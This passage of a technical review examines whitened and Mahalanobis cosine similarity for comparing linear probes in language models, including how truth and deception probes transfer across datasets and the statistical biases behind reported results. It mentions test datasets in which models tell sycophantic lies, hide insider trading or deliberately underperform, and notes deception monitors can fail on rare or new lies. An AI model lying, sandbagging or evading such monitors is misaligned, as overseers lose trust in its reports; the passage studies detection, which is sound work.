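If the whitening matrix is computed from the training and test inputs together, the network can do no better than chance on the test inputs. If it is computed from the training inputs alone, dot products between training and test inputs still carry information, so the network can interpolate. Wadia and colleagues confirmed both predictions on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Whitening also hurt performance when samples were plentiful. For small fully connected networks, a 20% gap remained even with about ten times as many images as dimensions.

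Learning speed explains part of this. In a linear model with squared error, the remaining error along an axis shrinks as e^(−λt), where λ is the variance along the axis and t is the training time. The model therefore learns the high-variance axes first, and stopping early keeps it from fitting noise on the low-variance ones. Whitening makes it learn all axes at the same speed. If training runs to completion, a linear model with more samples than dimensions makes the same predictions with or without whitening.

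These experiments trained new models on whitened inputs, so they do not measure how much whitening harms comparisons between existing vectors. But whitened cosines are computed from the same table of dot products, so they lose the same information when there are too few samples.

### Why short axes are the danger

When d is comparable to n, every entry of the sample covariance can be accurate while its eigenvalues are far from the true ones, as El Karoui and Kösters (2011), in *Geometric sensitivity of random matrix results*, explain. Consider a round Gaussian cloud with variance 1 in every direction. For large samples, the eigenvalues of its estimated covariance spread out between

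(1 − √(d/n))² and (1 + √(d/n))².

If the true covariance is the identity, the eigenvalues of the sample covariance Σ run from about 0.25 to 2.25 with 2,000 samples in 500 dimensions. The direction with the smallest eigenvalue has low variance only by chance, but Σ⁻¹ gives it a weight of 4 instead of 1. As the number of dimensions d approaches the number of samples n, the smallest eigenvalue approaches 0 and its weight under Σ⁻¹ grows without limit. Weighting by Σ is less sensitive to this error, because underestimating a variance of 1 can lower its weight by at most 1.

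Weighting by Σ also gives a more precise estimate than whitening. MCS is a correlation of scores, so its precision for fixed probes depends on the number of inputs and not on the number of dimensions. For Gaussian data and two vectors chosen independently of the sample, the whitened cosine is about as uncertain as a correlation computed from n − d inputs. With 1,000 inputs in 900 dimensions, that is about 100 inputs, while MCS uses all 1,000. This helps explain why Ying and colleagues could compute MCS in 8,192 dimensions with a few hundred to a few thousand examples, and why shrinking the covariance hardly changed their results.

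### Estimated distances are too large

Small samples also make classes look further apart than they are. Suppose we have n₁ and n₂ examples of two Gaussian classes with the same covariance, and n = n₁ + n₂. If we estimate the means and the within-class covariance from these examples, the expected value of the estimated squared distance is

(n − 2)/(n − d − 3) × (Δ² + dn/(n₁n₂)).

The added term dn/(n₁n₂) comes from noise in the estimated class means, which increases the apparent distance between the classes in each of the d dimensions. The factor in front arises because the inverse of the estimated covariance is, on average, larger than the inverse of the true covariance. The formula requires n to exceed d + 3.

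With 200 examples per class and a true Δ² of 4, the best probe separates the means by 2 standard deviations. The estimates are:

| Dimensions | Expected estimate of Δ² | Separation it implies | Separation the estimated Fisher direction achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.2 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 6.7 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| 300 | 28.7 | 5.4 | 1.0 |

The last column uses a result from *On the dimension effect of regularized linear discriminant analysis* (2017), which shows that using the sample covariance multiplies the achievable separation by about √(1 − d/n), even if we know the class means exactly. The estimated distance therefore rises as the probe gets worse. In 300 dimensions, even two identical classes would have an expected squared distance of 12.3. That distance would imply an AUROC of 0.99, although no probe can beat chance on identical classes.

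This bias probably affects the Fisher distances that Ying and colleagues report, which range from 88 to 478 for truth datasets in Llama-3.3-70B. They come from at most a few thousand examples in 8,192 dimensions, where the within-class covariance has no ordinary inverse. Gaussian classes 88 standard deviations apart would essentially never overlap. This matters because their explanation of why MCS predicts transfer assumes a large Fisher distance.

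Solving the formula for Δ² corrects the estimate, as *Notes on the Theory of Statistical Symbol Recognition* (2026) recommends for this kind of bias. The corrected value is right on average but noisy, and it can be negative. *Focused median bias reduction* (2026) instead adjusts the estimate so that it is about equally likely to fall above or below the true value, and reports more reliable confidence intervals for the squared distance. The classical formula also assumes Gaussian data. El Karoui and Kösters show that such results can change when the lengths of the data points vary a lot, even if the covariance stays the same.

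*A shrinkage estimation for large dimensional precision matrices using random matrix theory* (2012) describes another correction, which multiplies the inverse sample covariance by 1 − d/n. This reduces inflated distances but does not change a whitened cosine, because the factor cancels.

### Shrinkage, truncation and separate data

The sample covariance S is right on average but unstable when samples are few. A multiple of the identity matrix is stable but may be badly wrong, as *Covariance Estimation* (2012) puts the trade-off. *Shrinkage* mixes the two. The Ledoit–Wolf estimator, in the form that *Dependency-Aware Shrinkage Priors for High Dimensional Regression* (2025) gives, is

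Σ* = (1 − t)S + tmI, with t = b²/(a² + b²).

Here m is the average variance over the d coordinates, a² is the squared difference between the true covariance and mI, and b² is the expected squared difference between S and the true covariance. A noisier sample makes b² larger and moves the estimate closer to mI. Since a² and b² depend on the unknown true covariance, the method estimates them from the data. The squared difference between S and mI estimates a² + b², and the scatter of the individual points' contributions to S estimates b².

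Shrinkage keeps the axes of S and moves their variances towards the average. If the variances are 9 and 1, their average is 5, and t = 0.2 changes them to 8.2 and 1.8. All the new variances are positive, so Σ* always has an inverse.

The formula minimises the error in Σ, not in Σ⁻¹ or the final similarity. This can matter when one axis has far more variance than the rest. Suppose a layer has 1,000 axes, one with variance 10,000, 500 with variance 1 and 499 with variance 0.01. The average variance is about 10.5, so shrinking with t = 0.1 changes the variances of 1 and 0.01 to 1.95 and 1.06, which reduces the ratio between them from 100 to about 1.8. Removing a known outlier direction before estimating Σ would avoid this.

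*Nonlinear shrinkage* gives each eigenvalue its own correction. Ledoit and Wolf (2012), in *Nonlinear shrinkage estimation of large-dimensional covariance matrices*, say that linear shrinkage captures most of the possible improvement when d/n is large or the true eigenvalues are close together. Nonlinear shrinkage is therefore most worth trying when the true eigenvalues are widely spread and the sample is moderately large.

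A *ridge term* replaces S with S + κI, so an axis with variance λ gets the weight 1/(λ + κ). Axes with variance far above κ are whitened almost fully, while those far below it get nearly the same weight as each other. As κ increases from near zero, the measure moves from the fully whitened cosine to the ordinary cosine. For cosines, a ridge term is equivalent to linear shrinkage with κ = tm/(1 − t), differing only in how the strength is chosen. The method assumes that variances well below κ are too unreliable to use. Wadia and colleagues tested a similar compromise in second-order optimization, a training method closely related to whitening. On 10,240 CIFAR-10 images, an intermediate strength gave a lower test loss than ordinary gradient descent.

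*Truncation* keeps only the k longest axes and whitens within them. It assumes that the differences of interest lie along those axes, so it can delete a concept that changes the activations only slightly. The number k must also be much smaller than n, because keeping all n − 1 axes produces the collapse described above. Pires and Branco illustrate the benefit with methods that detect outliers. In their simulated Gaussian data with 2,000 variables, each method should have flagged about one point in a group of 40. Two methods that skipped the step of reducing the data to a few axes flagged medians of 12 and 17 points, while two similar methods that included it flagged a median of 2.

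*Separate data* means estimating Σ from one set of inputs and comparing vectors from another. This prevents the compared points from determining their own whitening matrix, but it does not improve the estimates of low-variance directions, so it works best with shrinkage or truncation. It assumes that both sets come from the same distribution and share no near-duplicates, such as prompts built from one template. Splitting the data also allows cross-validated distances, which remove the bias caused by noise in the class means.

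### A practical procedure

1. Decide whether the vectors are probes or displacements, then choose Σ or Σ⁻¹ accordingly. Choose texts, tokens and a layer that match the intended conclusion, and state whether Σ is the total or within-class covariance.
2. Compare the number of independent texts with the number of dimensions. Tokens from the same text are correlated, so 100 texts of 500 tokens are worth far less than 50,000 independent samples.
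3. Estimate Σ on separate data. If the measure needs Σ⁻¹, use shrinkage, a ridge term or truncation, and report its strength.
4. Repeat the comparison with weaker and stronger regularization, and with a second sample of texts. A ranking that changes under these variations is weak evidence.
5. Shuffle the class labels, recompute the class means, any probes and Σ if it depends on the labels, and repeat the whole comparison many times. In the 300-dimensional example, shuffled labels would give squared distances of about 12, so that is the baseline for the estimate of 28.7, not zero. When there are no labels to shuffle, simulated Gaussian data with the same sample size and covariance can serve as the control.

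## Predicting whether a probe transfers to new data

A probe that separates true from false statements in its training data may fail on other kinds of falsehood, so researchers want to predict where it will work. Ying and colleagues found that the Mahalanobis cosine similarity (MCS) between a probe and a second probe trained on the new data tracks the first probe's performance there almost perfectly, and much better than ordinary cosine similarity does. However, much of the prediction's accuracy comes from the new data's labels, which are used to train the second probe.

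### One truth direction or many

Work on transfer grew out of a dispute over whether a language model represents truth along one direction or several. Marks and Tegmark found a direction that separated true from false statements on several subjects, which suggested that one direction might work for all of them. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) argued for several directions in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, where they found that truth probes for different tasks were nearly perpendicular. The cosine between two probes only moderately predicted transfer. Ying and colleagues note that its correlation with AUROC across tasks was 0.59.

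*Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports similar geometry in five models of up to 8 billion parameters. It compares the directions that separate correct from incorrect answers on ARC-Challenge (school science), the biology part of the MMLU exam benchmark, and TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. Most cosines between these directions had absolute values below 0.17, and none exceeded 0.31.

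A small cosine between two truth probes is weak evidence that a model has separate notions of truth, because the cosine also depends on directions along which the activations hardly vary. Suppose two probes have identical weights of ±1 on 100 coordinates with variance 1, and unrelated weights of ±1 on 8,000 coordinates with variance 0.0001. Their cosine is about 100/8,100, or 0.01. Their Mahalanobis cosine similarity (MCS) is about 100/(100 + 0.8), or 0.99, because the 8,000 coordinates add almost nothing to the scores, so the two probes give nearly the same score to every input.

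Transfer failures are stronger evidence because they don't depend on a choice of similarity measure. Ying and colleagues review several. Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes trained on affirmative statements failed on negated ones. Bürger and colleagues later explained this failure with a two-dimensional truth subspace. Liu and colleagues found that probes trained on a single dataset lost about 25% in accuracy on others, while probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred well.

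Ying and colleagues propose that both sides are partly right. Under their *truthfulness spectrum hypothesis*, a model has some directions that separate truth from falsehood in every domain, some that work in only one, and many in between. A probe trained on one domain can mix all of these, so it may fail in other domains even if a general direction exists.

### Which truth probes transferred

To test this, Ying and colleagues built sets of true and false statements of five kinds: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. They added three existing tests of deception, in which a model plays a role, hides insider trading or deliberately underperforms. They also built the two harder datasets mentioned earlier, one of sycophantic lies and one of statements made when a model is prompted to be dishonest.

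For the sycophantic lies, they asked the model a multiple-choice question from science, mathematics or medicine, then asked it again after a message from a supposed expert who preferred a particular answer. If the model switched to the expert's answer, they counted its response as a lie. The matching honest example used the same question and expert, but the expert preferred the model's original answer, so the two examples differed only in the preferred answer and the model's response.

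The main experiments used logistic regression probes on layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on one of the five kinds of statement generally worked on the others. A probe trained on definitional statements, for example, reached an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical ones. None of these probes worked well on the two harder datasets, and a probe trained on sycophantic lies reached only 0.60 on definitional statements. Ordinary cosine was near zero for most pairs of datasets, including some with good transfer and some with poor transfer.

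MCS, computed with the covariance of the target data, distinguished these cases. A linear fit on MCS explained 98% of the variance in transfer AUROC (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for ordinary cosine. In simulations with five kinds of data, some of them far from Gaussian, R² was at least 0.957 for MCS and at most 0.553 for cosine.

The probes fail on sycophantic lies partly because of how developers train chat models. Probes trained on the definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements reached an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. These probes were also less similar to probes trained on sycophantic lies in the chat versions than in the base versions. In two Qwen models, similarity dropped only when the probes had a stronger penalty on large weights.

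A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one, which Ying and colleagues take as evidence that general truth directions exist. But they acknowledge that a sum of several domain-specific directions could also do well on all of those datasets. They did not test the joint probe on a domain missing from its training data, so the result doesn't show that it would catch a new kind of lie. They also warn that new kinds of deception may evade even broadly trained detectors.

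### Detecting falsehood without improving answers

A direction that detects falsehood in many domains might also make a model more truthful when added to its activations. To test this, Ying and colleagues first separated general directions from domain-specific ones. They trained a probe on all domains, removed its direction from the activations, trained another probe on what remained, and repeated this. The first general direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on insider trading. After removing the general directions, they trained probes on single domains. Most of these were accurate on their own domain but close to chance on others.

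They then steered Llama-3.1-8B with both kinds of direction on 1,024 factual questions. For each question, they compared the probability of the correct answer with that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. The domain-specific directions raised the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities by 0.05 on average (about a 5% increase in the ratio), and the general direction lowered it by 0.07 (about a 7% decrease). The general direction made both answers more likely, but increased the wrong answer's probability more.

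The effects are small, and the test favours directions that come from factual data. The direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm than the general one, so the general direction may have failed because it also responds to sycophancy. It may also have failed because both kinds of direction were probe weights, and the corresponding patterns Σw might have steered better. The experiment shows that a good general detector can be a poor steering vector, but not whether another general vector would improve the model's answers.

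### The relation in eight conditions

In a follow-up, Ying and colleagues tested whether the relation between MCS and AUROC holds more widely. They repeated the truth experiment at three other layers of Llama-3.3-70B and in two smaller models. They also trained probes on six gender classification datasets and eight general language benchmarks, with tasks such as judging whether a review is positive. In each of the resulting eight conditions, they split every target dataset in half. They used one half to train the reference probe and estimate the covariance, and the other to measure the AUROC of probes trained on other datasets.

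The table gives R² for a straight-line fit in five of the conditions. The last column uses only the variance of each coordinate and ignores covariances.

| Condition | MCS | Ordinary cosine | MCS with diagonal covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, layer 33, truth | 0.980 | 0.441 | 0.438 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, layer 33, gender | 0.976 | 0.723 | 0.675 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, layer 33, general benchmarks | 0.936 | 0.057 | 0.002 |
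| Llama-3.1-8B, truth | 0.935 | 0.530 | 0.438 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, truth | 0.994 | 0.656 | 0.717 |

At the other three layers, R² was between 0.96 and 0.99 for MCS and between 0.42 and 0.63 for cosine. The cosine result is somewhat unstable. For the same kind of data at layer 33, R² was 0.56 in the first study and 0.44 in the follow-up.

The diagonal version, which only standardizes each coordinate, did no better than ordinary cosine in most conditions, so the success of MCS comes from using the covariances between coordinates. Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage changed R² by at most 0.001. The choice of reference probe mattered more on the general benchmarks, where replacing logistic regression with the Fisher direction raised R² from 0.936 to 0.982.

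### Why the relation is almost a straight line

Ying and colleagues explain the near-line with a short calculation. Suppose the target dataset has two equally large classes, whose means differ by δ, and within-class covariance Σ_w. Each class mean lies ½δ from the overall mean, on opposite sides, so the total covariance is

Σ = Σ_w + ¼δδᵀ.

Let w be the probe whose transfer we want to predict, and let s be its signal-to-noise ratio on the target data. If the probe's scores are Gaussian in each class, its AUROC is Φ(s/√2), as we showed in the first section.

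Now let the reference probe f be the Fisher direction Σ_w⁻¹δ, and let Δ be the Fisher distance, the largest signal-to-noise ratio any probe can reach. Write v for wᵀΣ_w w, so that wᵀδ = s√v. Since Σ_w f = δ and δᵀf = Δ², the three terms in MCS are

- wᵀΣf = wᵀδ + ¼(wᵀδ)(δᵀf) = s√v(1 + ¼Δ²)
- wᵀΣw = v + ¼(wᵀδ)² = v(1 + ¼s²)
- fᵀΣf = Δ² + ¼Δ⁴ = Δ²(1 + ¼Δ²).

Dividing the first by the square roots of the other two gives

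MCS(w, f) = (s/Δ) · √((1 + ¼Δ²)/(1 + ¼s²)).

This formula requires no assumption about the shape of the distributions. When Δ is very large, it approaches

MCS = s/√(4 + s²).

AUROC and MCS now depend on the same number s. Both rise steeply near s = 0 and level off as s grows. Plotting one against the other cancels most of the curvature:

| s | AUROC | MCS for large Δ | 0.5 + 0.564 × MCS | Local slope |
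|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.638 | 0.243 | 0.637 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 0.760 | 0.447 | 0.752 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.921 | 0.707 | 0.899 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.983 | 0.832 | 0.969 | 0.35 |

The local slope is how fast AUROC rises per unit of MCS. To find it, divide the derivative of AUROC with respect to s by the derivative of MCS:

slope = √2 · φ(s/√2) · (1 + ¼s²)^(3/2),

where φ is the density of the standard Gaussian. As s moves away from 0, φ shrinks while the other factor grows. The slope starts at 1/√π, or about 0.564, peaks at 0.629 when s is √2, and falls towards zero for very good probes. The line in the table stays within about 0.02 of the true AUROC up to s = 4. It must fail in the end, because at an MCS of 1 it would predict an AUROC of 1.06.

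The line isn't needed for making predictions. Solving the limiting formula for s and substituting into the AUROC formula gives

AUROC = Φ(√2 · MCS/√(1 − MCS²)),

which is exact under the same assumptions and never exceeds 1.

The Gaussian assumption seems reasonable for these data. Ying and colleagues measured skewness (how lopsided a distribution is) and excess kurtosis (how heavy its tails are), both of which are 0 for a Gaussian. Skewness was within 0.5 of zero in 73% of cases, and excess kurtosis was within 1 of zero in 79%. The sycophancy dataset accounted for most of the heavy tails. The relationship also stayed nearly linear in simulations with clearly non-Gaussian scores.

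### Four ways the line breaks

The derivation requires the total covariance, a reference close to the Fisher direction, a large Fisher distance and classes of similar size. Ying and colleagues broke each condition in turn:

| Change | Data | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Within-class instead of total covariance | truth datasets | 0.83 |
| Difference of means as the reference | truth datasets | 0.79 |
| Fisher distances of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2 | simulated | 0.67 |
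| Positive class making up 50%, 10%, 2% and 0.4% of examples | simulated | 0.84 |

With the within-class covariance, MCS equals s/Δ instead of the formula above. It then rises in direct proportion to s while AUROC still levels off, so the relationship between MCS and AUROC is curved.

A difference of means generally differs from the Fisher direction, so the formula no longer applies.

When Fisher distances are small, the line differs between datasets. For s near 0, the slope is about 0.25 when Δ is 1, 0.40 when Δ is 2 and 0.47 when Δ is 3. Each of the four simulated datasets followed a line closely, but no single line fitted them all.

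If a fraction π of examples belongs to the positive class, π(1 − π) replaces ¼ throughout the formula. Class imbalance therefore lowers MCS without changing AUROC. For s = 2 and a very large Fisher distance, MCS is 0.71 with balanced classes but 0.27 when 2% of examples are positive, although AUROC is 0.92 in both cases. Applying the line for balanced classes to the second case would predict an AUROC of about 0.65. A monitor for rare events such as deception or misuse would face this problem, so its users should balance the classes before computing MCS or use the formula with the correct π.

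### How much of the prediction comes from the labels

The limiting formula has a simpler meaning that changes how impressive the near-line looks. Give each example in the target data a label y, 1 for one class and 0 for the other. With balanced classes, the covariance between the score w·x and y is ¼wᵀδ, or ¼s√v. The variance of y is ¼, and the variance of the score is v(1 + ¼s²). The correlation between score and label is therefore

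¼s√v / (½ · √v · √(1 + ¼s²)) = s/√(4 + s²).

This is exactly the limit of MCS. The full formula has a similar reading, since the reference probe's own correlation with the labels is Δ/√(4 + Δ²):

MCS(w, f) = (correlation of w's scores with the labels) / (correlation of f's scores with the labels).

If the reference fits the labels perfectly, its scores are the labels on another scale, so MCS measures how well the first probe's scores correlate with the labels. AUROC measures how well the same scores rank one class above the other. The two measures are almost certain to agree closely when the scores are roughly Gaussian.

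Anyone who can train the reference probe has labelled target data and could use it to compute the first probe's AUROC directly, without a reference probe or a covariance matrix. Because the first probe was trained on other data, its AUROC on the labelled half is a fair estimate of its AUROC on the other half. An R² of 0.98 is therefore much less surprising than it would be if MCS predicted transfer from the geometry of two probes alone.

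Ying and colleagues state that the method needs labelled target data. They measured AUROC on separate examples to avoid bias from overfitting, but they trained the reference probe and estimated the covariance on the same half of the data. MCS therefore uses the reference probe's scores on its own training examples, which match the labels better than its scores on new examples would. Estimating the covariance on the other half would show how much of the relation between MCS and AUROC depends on this overlap.

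### Whether the Fisher distances are real

The reference probes seem to have fit their training data almost perfectly. The reported Fisher distances range from 22 to 2,725 across the eight conditions. A distance of 20 already corresponds to a correlation of 0.995 with the labels, so the limiting formula is a close approximation in all eight conditions.

Small samples probably inflate these distances, as discussed in the previous section. An AUROC of 0.95 corresponds to a signal-to-noise ratio of only 2.3, and 0.99 to 3.3. Ying and colleagues report that every probe's AUROC on its own kind of data exceeded 0.95, which is consistent with a ratio of either 3 or 300. Even a perfect score on a few hundred test examples couldn't distinguish a ratio of 10 from one of 300.

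The target datasets contained between 371 and about 4,000 examples, and half of each was used for training. Each training set therefore had fewer examples than any of the three models has dimensions, so the within-class covariance has no ordinary inverse. The difference between the estimated class means usually has a component δ⊥ in directions where the training examples do not vary within either class. The two classes in the training data are perfectly separated along δ⊥, even if the labels are random.

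The size of the Fisher distance then depends on how one handles the missing inverse. To compute the Fisher direction, Ying and colleagues added a ridge term of 10⁻⁶, which treats directions without variation as if they had that variance. If they did the same for the distances, δ⊥ alone would add ‖δ⊥‖²/10⁻⁶ to the squared distance, so the distance would be at least 1,000 times the length of δ⊥. If that length were 0.3, the distance would be at least 300. With a ridge term 100 times smaller, it would be at least 3,000 for the same data.

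The reported distances increase with depth, which fits this explanation. Scaling up all activations by a constant leaves the true Fisher distance unchanged but increases ‖δ⊥‖, and therefore the ridge term's contribution. Activations typically grow longer in later layers of a transformer. In Llama-3.3-70B, the average reported distance rises from 123 at layer 20 to 285 at layer 33, 534 at layer 50 and 852 at layer 65, but the probes in the first study transferred best at intermediate layers. Shuffling the labels and recomputing the distances would test the explanation, since shuffled labels should give small distances if the reported ones measure real separation.

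This overfitting brings the datasets closer to a single line. Each reference probe fits its own training half almost perfectly, so the second factor in the formula is close to 1 for every dataset. If the probe's scores correlated with the labels only as strongly as its performance on new data implies, Δ might be around 3, and the slope would vary between datasets. The algebra is correct, but the large Fisher distances it relies on probably come from the small samples rather than from the model.

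### What MCS still adds

MCS is still better than cosine for deciding whether two probes do the same thing. The definitional and empirical truth probes looked almost unrelated by cosine, although one transferred to the other's data with an AUROC of 0.99. MCS corrects that error. It is the correlation between two probes' scores, so its meaning doesn't depend on the theory above. Anyone who claims that a model has separate representations of a concept because two probes are perpendicular should also check that the probes' scores are uncorrelated.

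Even without labels for the new data, MCS can measure how similarly two existing probes would score it, using unlabelled activations. But the AUROC formula applies only if the reference probe is close to the best probe for that data. Two probes can agree because both respond to the topic of a text, as in the earlier example of two opposed truth probes.

Ying and colleagues suggest finding the reference without labels, for example by contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for a direction that gives a statement and its negation opposite truth values. The prediction would then need no labels, but it would work only if the direction were good. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) reports an average AUROC of only 0.54 for CCS on three hallucination datasets, which is too close to chance (0.5) for a useful reference.

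Older work predicts transfer from agreement between classifiers. For many families of models, accuracy on new data is close to a linear function of accuracy on the original data after both are transformed by Φ⁻¹. In *agreement-on-the-line*, the rate at which pairs of models agree follows a line with the same slope. Researchers can estimate that line from agreement on unlabelled data and use it to predict accuracy without new labels. In 2025, Baek and colleagues proved a version for linear classifiers and Gaussian data, using a similarity that is algebraically the same as MCS.

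Ying and colleagues point out that their method predicts AUROC rather than accuracy and doesn't need the probe's performance on its original data. Agreement-on-the-line needs that performance but not target labels, which are often harder to get. However, *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions* (2023) finds that the linear relation behind agreement-on-the-line can be exact, approximate or absent, depending on how the two models are related and how strongly they are regularized.

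Ying and colleagues studied MCS only on two-class problems and only in the residual streams of language models that generate text one token at a time. They have no formula for references other than the Fisher direction and no guarantee for scores with heavy tails.

### When ordinary cosine tracks transfer

Ordinary cosine similarity sometimes correlates with how well a probe transfers. Lee and colleagues studied hallucination detection in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, using three datasets whose answers are already labelled as factual or hallucinated. For each dataset, they computed the difference δ between the mean activations of the two groups. Across six transfers from one dataset to another, the cosine between the two datasets' δ vectors had a correlation of 0.86 with transfer AUROC.

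Six transfers are very few, and they are not independent. Cosine is symmetric, so three datasets give only three cosines per model, each used for transfer in both directions. Even six independent points with a correlation of 0.86 would be compatible with a true correlation from about 0.2 to 0.98. The cosines also cover a narrow range, from 0.075 to 0.154. The study is therefore much weaker evidence for cosine than the follow-up by Ying and colleagues is against it.

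There is still a good reason to expect a relation, because Lee and colleagues compared displacements rather than probe weights. Suppose we use the difference of means δ_A from dataset A as a probe on dataset B. Its signal-to-noise ratio there is

s = δ_Aᵀδ_B / √(δ_AᵀΣ_Bδ_A) = ‖δ_B‖ · cos(δ_A, δ_B) / σ,

where Σ_B is the within-class covariance of dataset B and σ is the within-class standard deviation along δ_A. If ‖δ_B‖ and σ are similar in every transfer, s is proportional to the ordinary cosine. The covariance matters only through σ. This argument doesn't apply to the cosine between two sets of logistic regression weights, which include corrections for noise and arbitrary values on low-variance directions.

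The same formula shows why a probe can transfer poorly when the cosine is well above chance. The average cosine between datasets was 0.12, while random directions in about 4,000 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of 0.013. Within a dataset, the difference of means separated the classes by about 1.5 standard deviations. If σ is the same along both directions, s on a new dataset would be about 1.5 × 0.12 = 0.18, which gives an AUROC of 0.55.

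Lee and colleagues split TruthfulQA into two halves with different question categories to check whether the low cosines came from real differences between kinds of hallucination. The differences of means from the two halves had a cosine of 0.85. They conclude that different kinds of hallucination have different directions. But both halves share TruthfulQA's format and style of answer, so formatting could account for much of the similarity. In a small pilot test, the direction from labelled answers scored 0.48 on answers the model generated itself, and its cosine with the direction for those answers was −0.10.

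Cosine also cannot explain why transfer differs by direction. In Mistral-7B, after the probe had adapted to 500 examples from the new dataset, transfer from HaluEval to FaithDial reached an AUROC of 0.64, while transfer the other way reached 0.74. The cosine is 0.087 in both directions. MCS can give two values for one pair of probes because it uses the covariance of whichever dataset is the target.

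Cosine similarity and transfer are also associated in probes that detect machine-written text. In *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text*, Quaremba, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama-3-8B activations for 16 datasets from four benchmarks. When they tested probes on other datasets from the same benchmark, which differed in subject, language, text generator or writing task, the average AUROC for each target was between 0.81 and 0.99. Cosines between probes were high within benchmarks and moderate across them.

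Quaremba and colleagues' method may have helped cosine similarity here, because they reduced each layer's activations from 4,096 dimensions to the 100 directions of highest variance before training. This removes the low-variance directions, on which two equally good probes can have unrelated weights. MCS also discounts these directions. The probes performed almost as well without the reduction, but the cosine similarities between them could still have been much lower.

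## The causal inner product

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2024) defines a *causal inner product* using the covariance of a language model's unembedding vectors, one per output token, rather than the covariance of its activations. This inner product is meant to make two concepts perpendicular whenever they can vary independently, such as the language of a word and the sex of the person it refers to. Critics reply that in a space with thousands of dimensions, whitening makes almost any two concepts perpendicular, even related ones.

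### Two displacements for each concept

Park and colleagues define a concept as a factor that can change in a model's output while everything else stays the same. "King" and "queen" form a *counterfactual pair* for the male-to-female concept, as do "man" and "woman". Two concepts are *causally separable* if every combination of their values exists. Male-to-female and English-to-French are separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not separable because they cannot vary independently.

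Each concept W has two displacements. The *unembedding displacement* γ_W is the direction shared by all the differences between paired tokens, such as γ("queen") − γ("king"). If the final activation is λ, the log odds of "queen" over "king" are

λᵀ(γ("queen") − γ("king")),

so γ_W acts as a probe that reads the concept from the activation. Park and colleagues point out one difference from a trained probe. If French text were mostly about men, a probe for French could learn to respond to maleness too, while a displacement computed from word pairs would not.

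The *activation displacement* λ_W is the change in the final activation between two contexts that differ only in what they imply about W, such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,". Adding λ_W to an activation should raise the odds of W and leave the odds of every separable concept Z alone. Since the log odds for Z depend on the activation only through its product with γ_Z, this means that

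λ_Wᵀγ_W > 0 and λ_Wᵀγ_Z = 0.

These products are the same in all coordinates, but comparing γ_W with γ_Z requires a choice of inner product.

### From separable concepts to the inverse covariance

A causal inner product is any inner product γᵀMγ′ for which γ_WᵀMγ_Z = 0 whenever W and Z are separable. The vector Mγ_W therefore has a positive product with γ_W and a product of 0 with γ_Z for every Z separable from W, which are the two conditions on λ_W. If γ_W and these γ_Z together span the space, only one direction meets both conditions, so λ_W points along Mγ_W. A researcher can then estimate γ_W from word pairs and multiply it by M to get a steering vector, without finding matched contexts.

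To find M, suppose the model has d mutually separable concepts, where d is the number of coordinates, and their unembedding displacements form a basis. Scale each displacement γ_i so that γ_iᵀMγ_i = 1, and let G be the matrix whose columns are the scaled displacements. Let Σ_γ be the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, counting each vocabulary token once.

1. The displacements are perpendicular under M and have length 1, so GᵀMG = I and M⁻¹ = GGᵀ.
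2. The activation displacement of concept i is λ_i = Mγ_i.
3. Park and colleagues assume that if we draw a token at random from the vocabulary, its scores λ_iᵀγ and λ_jᵀγ are independent. Learning that a random token is French should tell us little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. The proof needs only zero correlation, so λ_iᵀΣ_γλ_j = 0 for every i ≠ j.
4. In matrix form, GᵀMΣ_γMG is diagonal. Call it D⁻¹. By step 1, MG = (Gᵀ)⁻¹, so Σ_γ = GD⁻¹Gᵀ.

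If D is the identity matrix, then Σ_γ = GGᵀ = M⁻¹, and therefore

M = Σ_γ⁻¹.

The causal inner product is thus the whitened inner product from earlier sections, applied to unembedding vectors.

The assumption in step 3 concerns tokens drawn uniformly from the vocabulary, and Park and colleagues stress that it need not hold for words drawn from text. The choice D = I has less support, because they say they have no principle for choosing D, which has d free entries. One practical advantage of the identity is that any other choice would require knowing G, and therefore d separable concepts, in advance.

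The d basis concepts are perpendicular for every choice of D, but nearly all other angles depend on D. For example, if two separable concepts have displacements (1, 0) and (0, 1), then M = diag(a, b) for some positive a and b. The cosine between (1, 1) and (1, −1) is then (a − b)/(a + b), which is 0 if a = b and 0.8 if a = 9b. The theory therefore predicts which concepts should have a similarity of 0, but the similarities between related concepts depend partly on the arbitrary choice of D.

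### Experiments on LLaMA-2

Park and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and uses vectors with 4,096 coordinates. They used 27 concepts, each with 4 to 63 counterfactual pairs of single-token words. Most of the concepts came from a standard set of word analogies and covered inflections ("accept" and "accepts"), comparatives, plurals and facts such as capital cities. Four were pairs of languages, and one contrasted common words with rarer synonyms.

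They first tested whether the counterfactual pairs for one concept share a direction. For each pair, they used all the other pairs to estimate the concept's direction, then projected the held-out pair's difference onto it. As a baseline, they also projected the differences between the words in 100,000 random pairs. Counterfactual pairs aligned with their concept's direction much more than random pairs did, except for the concept that links a thing to one of its parts ("bus" and "seats"). This is good evidence that a concept has a consistent direction, because each pair was left out of the estimate it was tested against.

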